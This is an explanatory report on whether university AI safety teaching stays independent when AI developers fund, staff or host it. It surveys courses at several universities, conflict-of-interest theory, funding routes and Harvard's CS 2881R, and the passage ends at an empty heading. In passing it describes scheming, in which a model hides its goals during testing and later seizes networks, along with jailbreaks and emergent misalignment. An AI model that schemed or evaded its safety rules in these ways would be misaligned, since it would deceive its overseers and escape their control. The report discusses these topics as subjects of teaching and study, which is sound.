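# Academic independence in university AI safety teaching funded or hosted by AI developers

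## What do universities teach as AI safety, and what would independence mean?

AI safety is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from faulty outputs, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, to the loss of human control over AI altogether. Universities in North America and Europe now teach the subject for credit, mostly in computer science departments. Some of this teaching relies on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees give guest lectures and, in at least one case, have taught a whole course. The companies' papers make up much of the reading lists, and some of the departments receive money from them. Because these companies also make the systems that students learn to examine, their involvement raises the question of academic independence,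 or whether instructors who depend on a developer can still teach what they believe to be true about it.

### What the courses contain

AI safety has no standard syllabus, and courses under that name differ a good deal in level and method. CS120 at Stanford (2025) is an introductory course that Max Lamparth taught in autumn 2025, with two lectures a week, weekly quizzes and a final project. Its topics include training models on human preferences, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), governance, and "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them). SERI's *Courses*, a list from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, includes a version of the course for which a machine learning background is helpful but not required.

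Debate took up most of the time in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar that Peter Henderson ran that spring. Each week, panels of students debated a research paper, some defending it and others attacking it as journal reviewers might, and the rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate. The seminar began with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) and alignment (making a system pursue the aims its builders intend). It ended with legal liability, concentrated power and the economic effects of AI.

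Fazl Barez taught Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) over five days in October. The lectures were open to every Oxford student, but the afternoon labs were only for students at one doctoral training centre. Those students also wrote a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail. The week covered deceptive behaviour by models, the main training methods, interpretability and governance, and ended with a day of guest speakers.

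The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is a more conventional master's lecture course with exercises. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping scheduled it for April to July 2026. Its module entry requires a project and a closed-book exam, and lists practical weaknesses such as jailbreaks and invented facts alongside watermarking, copyright and the control of increasingly capable systems.

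The Fields Institute's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) requires more theory. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches it in person and over Zoom from September to December 2026, and it is free to students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliate universities. The course starts with forecasts of AI capabilities, including the feedback that may follow once AI automates AI research. Later weeks cover game theory, provable safety guarantees and mathematical models of power-seeking. The grade is based on a research project because many of the field's basic questions are still open.

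Other courses define the subject differently. Scott Niekum's *CS 690S* at UMass (2026) is mostly about how machines learn objectives from people, with one session on "AI risks" and another on deception. Niekum declines to adopt a particular definition of alignment. An earlier Princeton seminar, *AI Safety & Alignment*, left out AI fairness because other courses covered it. Stanford also divides these topics between courses. Its *Course Schedule* (2025) lists CS120 in the same term as separate courses on algorithmic fairness, on equity and governance, and on AI law and policy. Stanford also offers a course on preventing human extinction. A topic missing from one syllabus may therefore be taught in another course, so anyone looking for bias in a course has to check the university's related courses first.

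Some teaching also happens outside the curriculum. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with weekly discussions and no work between meetings. It covers some of the same topics as the formal courses, including misaligned objectives and AI policy. Students who distrust what it teaches can stop going, which is harder to do in a course they need for credits and a grade. This is one reason to hold university courses to a stricter standard.

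### Catastrophic risks and near-term harms

People who argue about what such courses should contain usually divide the subject in two. Near-term harms are harms that AI already causes, or soon will, at a smaller scale, such as bias, fraud, emotional dependence or job loss. A legal research tool that cites a case no court ever decided, and so costs a client a lawsuit, does harm of this sort. (Princeton's students could choose a study of such tools for their debates.)

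Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. For example, a system might learn in training to conceal its goals, behave well while its developers test it, and after release take control of computer networks in a way that people could not reverse. Researchers call this concealment "scheming", and Barez included it in the first day of the Oxford course.

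The two categories are easier to separate by scale than by timing, since a catastrophe could also come soon. Many topics belong to both. The weakness that lets a fraudster jailbreak a chatbot to write scam letters might let someone else get help with a biological weapon, and the technical lecture on jailbreaks could be the same in either case. The difference is in which example the lecturer picks and how long they spend on it, and a published syllabus seldom records either.

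The division matters here because people distrust the developers for two opposite reasons. One worry is that a course with company ties will cover only manageable, near-term problems and leave out the possibility that the companies' central project is itself dangerous. The other is that talk of future catastrophe benefits the companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from people those products are hurting now.

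### Conflict of interest

Much of medicine uses a definition of "conflict of interest" that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) gives it as a "set of conditions in which professional judgment concerning a primary interest" is prone to undue influence from a secondary interest. This is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which often sounds like a charge of corruption.

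The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work. Thompson's examples were a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* added the quality of medical education. In an AI safety course, the equivalent is giving students an accurate view of the risks and of how well existing safeguards work.

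A secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to gain. Besides money, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) lists career advancement, recognition and help for one's own students. A lecturer who hopes that Anthropic will hire her graduates has a secondary interest even if the company has never paid her. So does a lecturer whose grant comes from a foundation devoted to preventing AI catastrophe, although that interest tends to bias her teaching in the opposite direction. Most such interests are legitimate. Their influence becomes undue when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision, such as what to leave out of a lecture.

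A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone does anything wrong. The National Academies' committee called the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". A lecturer who also works at OpenAI has a conflict of interest because she holds both jobs, and saying so does not accuse her of misconduct.

Professionals often object that others should judge them by their work and ignore their finances. Thompson considered a version of this objection that mentions "the content of the lecture", and replied that many people affected by a professional's decisions cannot assess those decisions, while those who can may do so only after the damage is done. He was writing about medicine, but his reply also applies well to teaching. Students take a course because they do not yet know the subject, so they are poorly placed to notice what the lecturer has left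 out. Examining the lecturer's motives instead would be intrusive and would rarely settle the question, since people are not always aware of their own motives.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which for Thompson depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. A long and close relationship is worse than a single payment, so a developer's employee who runs a whole course has a more serious conflict than an instructor who once accepted a fee for a talk. Wide personal discretion is also worse than work that follows settled conventions. This makes conflicts in AI safety teaching more serious in general, because the field has no standard syllabus and almost everything is at the instructor's discretion. Thompson also counted accountability, so review by colleagues with no ties to the developer would make a conflict less serious.

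He also noticed that industry ties can harm honest instructors. Students who know of a professor's links with industry may discount even the professor's criticisms of it, suspecting overcompensation. An instructor with company ties can therefore lose credibility both when defending industry and when criticizing it, even if the lectures are unbiased.

### Academic independence

An instructor or a university has academic independence when no funder controls a course's topics, teachers or conclusions. A conflict of interest, by contrast, is about one person's circumstances.

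These powers have a long history in American universities. The American Association of University Professors' *Recommended Principles & Practices to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* quotes a 1915 declaration in which professors held that a university teacher must be "exempt from any pecuniary motive or inducement" to hold or express a conclusion. In 1957 Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court listed four freedoms of a university, which MR Online reproduces: to decide on academic grounds who may teach, what they may teach, how they teach it and whom to admit. Frankfurter was responding to government pressure rather than corporate funding. Middle Tennessee State University's *Sweezy v. New Hampshire (1957)* recounts that the case arose because a state attorney general had demanded that Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist, disclose what he had told students in a guest lecture. A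 company that offers money cannot jail anyone, and a university can refuse the offer, but it can also agree to give up the freedoms Frankfurter listed.

The power to choose topics is the easiest to misread from outside. The instructors of the earlier Princeton seminar used this power when they left out fairness, and they openly gave their reason. If a sponsor had asked for the same omission, they would have lost this power, but the lecture list would have looked the same.

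Independence also depends on who chooses the lecturers. Oxford's guest lecturers in 2025 were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the governance researcher Robert Trager and two Google DeepMind employees. An instructor can invite company employees and remain independent as long as they are free to invite someone else, or nobody. A company would restrict that freedom if it made its support conditional on a teaching slot for its employees.

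An instructor may have both of these powers and still lack freedom over conclusions. Someone who works for a developer may choose every reading and guest, yet have to keep confidential the facts that would settle an argument in class. Conversely, a company might pay for a post, approve the person who fills it and never interfere again. It therefore makes little sense to call a course "independent" or "captured" without asking about topics, teachers and conclusions separately.

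Academic independence can belong to the university or to its lecturers. The article that MR Online summarises warns that universities run like corporations can use Frankfurter's opinion to claim academic freedom for the institution itself. A university president who signs an agreement with a developer exercises the university's autonomy, but the agreement may narrow the choices of lecturers who have to teach under it.

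### Why the question is sharper in AI safety

Of the many university subjects with ties to industry, medicine is the closest parallel to AI safety, because drug companies make the products that medical students must learn to judge. AI safety courses depend on industry even more, because developers hold the models and much of the data, employ many of the experts, and are themselves what the courses must assess.

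Developers' employees gave two of the six guest sessions on Stanford's 2025 timetable and made up half of Oxford's guest lecturers. The developers' influence on course content is larger. Barez's second day at Oxford covered four methods of making models safer: reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic helped devise all four. An instructor who invited no speakers from the companies would still be teaching their ideas, and rightly, because students need to understand these methods. At Princeton, Henderson responded by putting developers' papers on the same reading list as papers that attack their methods, and by making students argue both sides.

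Data and models are harder to replace. In October 2025 two OpenAI employees lectured at Stanford on AI and mental health. OpenAI has evidence on this subject that hardly anyone else can see, namely what its users type when they are in distress. Stanford lists neither slides nor a recording for the session and gives no reason. The omission may mean nothing, since Stanford had told students that guest lectures might go unrecorded, and it does list a recording of the Anthropic employee's lecture. Still, outsiders have no way to check what the students heard. Developers also generally keep the inner workings of their leading models private, so a class that wants to look inside a model has to use a different one.

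The dependence is strongest where instructors have to explain how well the newest safeguards work. It is weaker for much of the Fields Institute's course, which is mathematics that anyone can check by hand, and for jailbreaks, which the Tübingen instructors can demonstrate on any public chatbot.

In March 2025, Boaz Barak spoke to a Princeton class about deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Barak is a professor at Harvard and, as a note to his students there (2025) discloses, also a member of OpenAI's technical staff. According to his abstract, the method makes a model both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The students could prepare questions for him in advance. Few people could have explained the method better, but the students could not have retrained OpenAI's model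 to check his claims.

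## How do AI developers fund, staff and host this teaching?

Barak works for both Harvard and OpenAI, which is about as close as a tie between a developer and a university teacher can be. Most ties are looser. A company may lend a speaker for an afternoon, give a laboratory free computing time or pay a research centre a yearly fee. Some money for AI safety courses has also come from a foundation whose main donors invested in Anthropic. When the tie is more distant, the company has less contact with students, but the sums are often larger and harder to trace.

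### Staff with company jobs

A person with a dual appointment holds a university post and a company job at the same time. The clearest example is Barak, who has taught a whole AI safety course at Harvard. Marco Pavone at Stanford is another. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies that might pay to join the centre, lists him as both a faculty affiliate in aeronautics and a Distinguished Research Scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA. He works on the safety of self-driving vehicles and co-teaches a robotics course that the centre counts as part of its AI safety teaching. NVIDIA supplies the frontier developers and is not usually counted as one of them, but it also sells technology for self-driving vehicles, so Pavone's company job is related to his subject.

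Other people hold the two jobs one after the other. Azalia Mirhoseini, now on Stanford's computer science faculty, used to work at Anthropic on the reliability of its model, Claude. The centre tells prospective members that its former Anthropic researchers offer insight into how such models fail. Academics also move to AI developers. Techzine reports that Anthropic has recruited Matt Botvinick of Princeton and the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia for the Anthropic Institute, its new group studying AI's effects on society.

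A professor who has left an AI company may still own shares in it. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A university that asks staff only about their current employers would miss any shares they still hold in former employers.

Consulting is a looser tie. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who teaches Stanford's course on AI and mental health, has advised TikTok and Pinterest.

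### Guest lecturers and free computing

Guest lectures by developers' employees, like those at Stanford and Oxford, require much less commitment. An instructor can arrange one by email, without an agreement between the company and the university, and keeps control of the rest of the course. Often the only public record is the speaker's name on a timetable, which does not show whether anyone paid the speaker or approved the slides in advance.

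Few departments can afford the hardware for experiments on large models, so companies often give compute credits, meaning free use of their models or computers, in place of cash. Even organisations that refuse a developer's money may accept these credits. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But developers give it a good deal of free model use for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR has little choice, since it must run the models to test them. A class that wants to run large experiments on a commercial model faces much the same problem, unless its university pays.

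NVIDIA announced a much larger gift of computing power to British researchers on 14 October 2026, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. NVIDIA values the gift at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, and has reserved it for research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most of it will go to the wider British research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London.

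NVIDIA will pay for the computing time through British cloud companies that are its partners, but when it announced the gift it had yet to agree on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's own products, including OpenShell, its software for running agents securely. Students on those projects may learn to make agents safe with the donor's tools, whereas a cash grant would have let their supervisors choose. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), published in Imperial's student newspaper, notes that the college has not disclosed which projects or departments will benefit. The gift is for research and NVIDIA did not mention courses, so any effect on teaching would come through the doctoral students and lecturers who use the computers.

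### Paying to join a university centre

In an industry membership programme, companies pay a university centre a yearly fee for access, recognition and a say in research themes. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of the School of Engineering, offered three membership levels in its February 2026 prospectus. Members renew each year, but the centre would prefer a three-year commitment, which costs a total of $900,000 at the highest level.

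| Level | Yearly fee | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to the annual summit and other events, display of its logo, and a discount on some executive courses |
| Associate | $150,000 | All of the above, plus access to students for recruitment, a yearly meeting with selected faculty, engagement with one research theme, and the right to nominate speakers for online "fireside chats" |
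| Strategic | $300,000 | All of the above, but with two research themes and two faculty meetings a year, plus contact with several research groups, support for research or a scholar in the company's name, and keynote recognition at the summit |

Associate and Strategic members can also pay extra for a visiting scholar position, subject to Stanford's rules on visitors.

None of these levels gives a company a say in a syllabus or in who teaches a course. The closest right is to nominate speakers for events outside the curriculum. However, the courses are part of what the centre offers companies. It lists 13, including CS120, the introduction to AI safety, and describes them as a pipeline for researchers and practitioners, "many of whom are available for industry recruiting". Like careers fairs, this helps students who want these jobs, but it also gives the centre a financial reason to teach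 what its members look for in recruits.

Companies can have more say over research. The centre promises "direct influence on research direction", and Strategic members work with faculty to define flagship projects on their own most pressing safety problems. However, the centre shares all results of member-funded research with the public as well as with other members, and releases any software as open source. A member can ask for additional money to go to a particular area or a named professor, but the programme director decides how to allocate it. These rules stop a company from paying for secret results, but they do less to limit its influence over which questions are studied, because sharing results doesn't reveal which studies were never done.

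The centre also tells companies that joining signals their "commitment to responsible AI" to regulators, customers and the public. Because it is offering members the benefit of its reputation, it could find it awkward to criticise one later.

The centre lists no frontier developers among its members or sponsors. Its members are the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, the consultancy Accenture, and NRI. Other sponsors include Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, two US government agencies, and two philanthropic organisations concerned with catastrophic risk (the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy). The prospectus is good evidence of the terms on which a leading university will offer companies access to its AI safety work, but not that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has accepted them. The most obvious conflict of interest would arise in a course on autonomous vehicles,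 where a lecturer might have to assess Torc's trucks.

### Courses and fellowships that developers run

Some developers teach AI safety themselves. In February 2025 Google DeepMind released a free short course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The company's researchers explain in recorded talks why such a system might pursue aims that nobody intended and how the company hopes to prevent this. If a university instructor assigns the talks, the company supplies part of the course without sending anyone to campus.

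Fellowships involve fewer people but tie them more closely to the company. In December 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. In late 2024 Anthropic announced a fellowship programme in which it pays outsiders to work on safety projects for several months, with its own researchers as mentors. Each company selects its own fellows, some of whom may later teach AI safety at a university.

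The developers' largest training schemes may have little to do with safety. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career fellows at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. The fellows learn to use AI rather than to examine it for dangers. Fortune (2026) reported that the program's partner is CodePath, a nonprofit that helps low-income and first-generation students.

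### Pooled research funds

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and someone else chooses the grantees. The main example with money from frontier developers is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It began with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, along with charities and public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

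The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received money. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, and could come with cloud computing and free use of commercial models.

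OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's contribution does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that the fund can support. This is credible for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI announced its grant. The same argument does not apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the fund from the beginning, although they too left the selection to the institute.

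People with ties to developers still have a role in the project. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an expert advisory board leads it. One member is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The department describes another, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he had also joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The institute employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is also an overlap with a nonprofit, as Yoshua Bengio is on the advisory board and LawZero, which he founded, received one of the first grants. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this.

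The Alignment Project funds research, not courses. But university research grants commonly support doctoral students, and the project's recipients include professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. A student on one of these projects may depend partly on OpenAI's money even though OpenAI chose neither the project nor the student. The support may also be short-lived. In February 2026 the institute planned to open a second round that summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

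### Course grants from a foundation

The clearest case of an outside funder paying for new AI safety courses at universities is Open Philanthropy, a foundation rather than an AI developer. It ran a programme of course development grants, now closed. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

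Coefficient Giving sought courses on AI alignment, the long-run effects of AI, engineered pandemics and other global catastrophic risks. It also wanted courses on effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and on longtermism, the view that people should give significant weight to the distant future. It asked that alignment courses discuss the risks, "especially potential existential risks". Near-term harms were not among its main topics, although it would in principle consider other proposals.

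A mid-career academic could expect about $30,000 to $50,000. The money could pay for a summer salary, someone to cover the instructor's other teaching, student assistants, and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. Applicants sent a one-page outline, a short reading list and a budget, and could change the outline afterwards if they kept to the topic.

After the course, they had to give the foundation the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone, as well as the final exam if their university allowed it. The foundation hoped they would teach the course at least three times but did not require it.

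It also said it would be excited to fund people with "original (including critical) perspectives", and invited courses on the philosophical case both for and against longtermism. Formally, the foundation chose which topics to fund but left the conclusions to the instructors, which is more freedom than a sponsor with a product to defend might allow. Still, instructors who hoped for another grant knew that the foundation would read their syllabus, which may have limited that freedom.

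The 17 entries on the foundation's list of past grantees include courses on human-AI alignment, law and AI, and interpretability, but also several on longtermism or effective altruism with no AI in the title. The foundation also listed some courses that it had not funded but would have liked to, so some universities taught catastrophic risk without its money. These courses included *Preventing Human Extinction*, by two Stanford instructors, and a course on economic growth and AI by Korinek, whom Anthropic later recruited.

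The foundation still pays for teaching, but less of it is now part of the curriculum. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports fellowships, bootcamps and courses that bring people into the field, and has a separate application route for university student groups. Past recipients include BlueDot, which runs online courses on AI safety and governance, and MATS, which runs research and teaching programmes in Berkeley. The scheme has a more practical aim than the course grants had, as it is meant to get more people into careers devoted to the risks of advanced AI.

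### The donors' shares in Anthropic

These grants are an indirect tie to a developer because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna says the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, although they gave $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017.

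The size of the stake is uncertain. Forbes put it at $500 million in November 2025 and later gave an upper limit of 0.8% of the company. Protos calculated that 0.8% would have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Anthropic joined the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make 0.8% worth $12 billion, but the actual stake may be much smaller.

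It is also unclear who holds the shares. Moskovitz has written that they are "entirely in our foundation", with no personal benefit to him. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that they did not go to Coefficient. Neither the couple nor Coefficient appears to have named the holder, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes it as an undisclosed nonprofit. If both men are right, the couple cannot profit personally when Anthropic's shares rise, but they will have more to give away. Coefficient could then have more to spend on AI safety, even though it owns none of the shares.

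There are also personal ties between the funder and AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that Coefficient has favoured Anthropic in its grants for teaching. But an instructor who accepted a course grant may have had a secondary interest that neither they nor their students could easily have known about.

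### What Anthropic's pledges could pay for

Shares pledged by Anthropic, its employees and its founders could soon matter much more than Moskovitz's. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what they had promised to charity by the time of the company's stock market debut. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. The seven founders intend to give away 80% of their personal holdings, worth $112 billion at the initial share price, but in its filing to investors the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

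Neither the company nor the founders have earmarked this money for AI safety teaching. Little of it will be available soon, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait longer. But courses are cheap enough that one per cent of the employees' pledged shares, about $230 million, would pay for at least 4,600 grants of the size that Open Philanthropy used to make. A few employees with an interest in education could become the main funders of AI safety teaching without Anthropic deciding to pay for it.

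The company wholly owns its fund. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out that this keeps decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary, whereas a US foundation has to publish tax returns. Employees can choose their own causes, but many may take advice. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger told him that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Smith expects the other channel to be the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025.

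Some people in the field expect this money to favour work that suits the developers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that such groups would receive little from Anthropic's staff, while groups whose work makes the company look responsible might receive a lot. This is still a prediction, because most of the money has not yet been distributed. Employees who worry about AI might also fund the company's critics.

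A fall in share prices would create a different problem. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that budgets for outside scrutiny of AI will come to rise and fall with the value of the companies being examined. So far the argument applies only partly, because most of the money Coefficient has given away came from a Facebook fortune. It would apply much more to a university that relied on annual gifts of Anthropic shares to pay for permanent teaching posts.

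### What is not public

There appears to be no public register of ties between AI developers and university teachers, so the extent of these ties is unknown. Most documented cases are public because someone wanted to publicise them. Stanford's centre was looking for members, and NVIDIA and OpenAI were announcing gifts. Hardly anyone has the same reason to publicise a lecturer's consulting fees or shares in a former employer. Developers' employees can also give anonymously through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants, so a university may not know that a gift came from them. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of large gifts among these ties and gives little idea of how common smaller ties are.

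## What happened when an OpenAI employee taught AI safety at Harvard?

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course, the graduate seminar CS 2881R, in autumn 2025 while working part time on OpenAI's alignment team. The course is much better documented than most teaching with company ties. Barak published the schedule, the readings, nearly all the lectures and the students' official evaluation, and partway through the term he wrote about his own conflict of interest. One course is not enough evidence of what usually happens when a developer's employee teaches, but these records allow a close look at how the conflict arose and what students thought of it.

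### Planning and admission

Barak asked for public advice before he settled the syllabus. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), posted in July on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he proposed a course that would be about 80% technical and cover the many ways AI could go wrong, from bias and surveillance to loss of control. LessWrong's index of posts about the course, *CS 2881r* (2025), shows 23 comments on the post. One came from an employee of Redwood Research, an independent organisation that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The employee recommended spending a fairly large part of the course on scheming, but warned that working at Redwood biased this advice. The eventual schedule included a session on scheming, with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris as one of two guest lecturers.

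Barak still made the decisions. He told the forum that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and did not plan to adopt another curriculum wholesale. Professors often design graduate seminars this way, but in Thompson's account, such wide personal discretion makes a conflict of interest more serious.

Students at Harvard and MIT had to apply for a place. Barak capped enrolment to keep discussion workable and limit computing costs, as he explained in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). For "homework zero", applicants reproduced a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely.

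The head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, describes how the course went in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Some 274 people filled in an interest form, and about 70 took the course after the staff selected them based on their homework, interest and background. About half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of whom were working towards a PhD.

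### What the students did

The class met 13 times for almost three hours each, and attendance was compulsory. Students read papers in advance and commented on them online. In most weeks, a group of about four also presented a small experiment related to the lecture. For the midterm assignment, students recreated one of five published results with a small variation, such as trying it on a different model. They finished with a research paper and a poster. The roughly 23 final projects included one on how a model can pick up another model's hidden preferences from apparently unrelated data, and one on "AI psychosis".

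Rinberg came to see replication as a natural role for universities. Many AI safety papers, he wrote, amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and academics can find out when the results don't hold. Replication also makes a class less dependent on developers, since students can check a company's results themselves. However, they need access to a suitable model to do so.

The share of required readings that came from AI companies varied widely between sessions. Before the session on how developers train modern models, students had to read five papers, all from AI developers. OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each produced two and Anthropic one. Barak co-wrote one of the OpenAI papers, on deliberative alignment. As at Oxford, companies dominated the readings on training because they had devised the methods. Outside researchers wrote all four required readings on recursive self-improvement,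 in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable, although one of the four was a presentation given at Anthropic.

### Reimbursements and credits

Students did not have to pay much for their experiments. Barak offered applicants up to $40 each for computing costs on homework zero. Rinberg recalls that Barak later provided about $50 per group for the midterm projects and $500 for each final project, though most students used much less. Funding every final project in full would have cost about $11,500. In the course evaluation, one student thanked Barak for "OpenAI credits".

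No public account identifies the source of this money, which could have been Harvard, OpenAI or Barak's own research funds. Even the credits may not have been a gift from OpenAI, since anyone can buy them. The sums are small compared with the grants and memberships that universities accept elsewhere. Still, whoever paid, free use of one company's models gave students a practical reason to build their projects on them. The source could have been disclosed in a sentence on the course page.

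### Disclosure of the conflict

Barak disclosed his OpenAI job in a note headed "potential conflict of interest" on the page for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025). He told students that the class would discuss models from several companies, and encouraged them to use more than one company's models in their own work. Anyone with concerns could contact him, the other course staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would consider it a great success if his graduates went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

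The teaching staff worked under Barak, so the offer to hear complaints was useful mainly because it included the administration. The note did not mention how much OpenAI paid him or whether he held shares in the company.

He was more specific about the practical difficulties in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), which he posted after four lectures. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI than from elsewhere. He also knew OpenAI's own work best, including deliberative alignment and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. He was trying to present more than an OpenAI perspective, but was "not yet sure" how well he was managing and expected to find out from the students. Both difficulties could arise without pressure from OpenAI, because any instructor short of time will tend to invite acquaintances and teach familiar material, and his came largely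 from one company.

OpenAI may also have gained something from the class. In the fourth session, students wrote their own model specifications, and Barak reported that some of the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's. Many students would probably be pleased to have that influence, but the conflict-of-interest note had not mentioned that class exercises could give ideas to the instructor's other employer.

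### Who gave the guest lectures

One reader of Barak's post was surprised that he found outside speakers harder to get, since cold emails often work in this field. Barak replied that he already had some great ones and listed seven from outside OpenAI, four of whom worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The list is good evidence against the worry that he would favour OpenAI over its rivals, but weaker evidence against the worry that students would hear mainly from developers.

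The schedule names ten guests, and Barak's list adds Joel Becker of METR.

| Employer | Named guests | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4: Ziad Reslan, Ronnie Chatterji, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao | Content policies; economic impacts; interpretability |
| Anthropic | 3: Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr, Jack Lindsey | Jailbreaks and security; interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | 1: Neel Nanda | Interpretability |
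| Independent research organisations | 3: Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Joel Becker (METR) | Scheming and deception; Becker's topic is not listed |

AI developers employed eight of the 11 named guests. There were probably more than 11 guests, because the schedule names none for several weeks, yet Rinberg writes that most lectures relied heavily on guests. One student also praised "the economists' presentations", although the schedule names only one economist. Neither the schedule nor Barak's list gives a university affiliation for any of the 11, but some of the unnamed guests may have been academics.

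The share of speakers who work for AI developers matters more for some topics than for others. Carlini is a leading researcher on attacks against AI models, and few people outside the companies know as much about interpretability as the four who spoke on it. It is harder to argue that only OpenAI could supply a lecturer on content policies or the economic impacts of AI. OpenAI's chief economist gave the session on economic impacts, which covered job losses, inequality and possible policy responses. Economists at many universities study the same questions and do not work for a company whose products may be displacing workers. Two outsiders spoke on scheming and deception, which was appropriate because developers have an obvious interest in reassuring people about that topic.

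Knowing a guest's employer is not enough to tell what the guest said, because company researchers can be frank about their employers' failures and independent researchers can be uncritical. Barak recorded most of the lectures, so anyone can watch those and check. That is not possible for the OpenAI employees' session at Stanford.

### What the students thought

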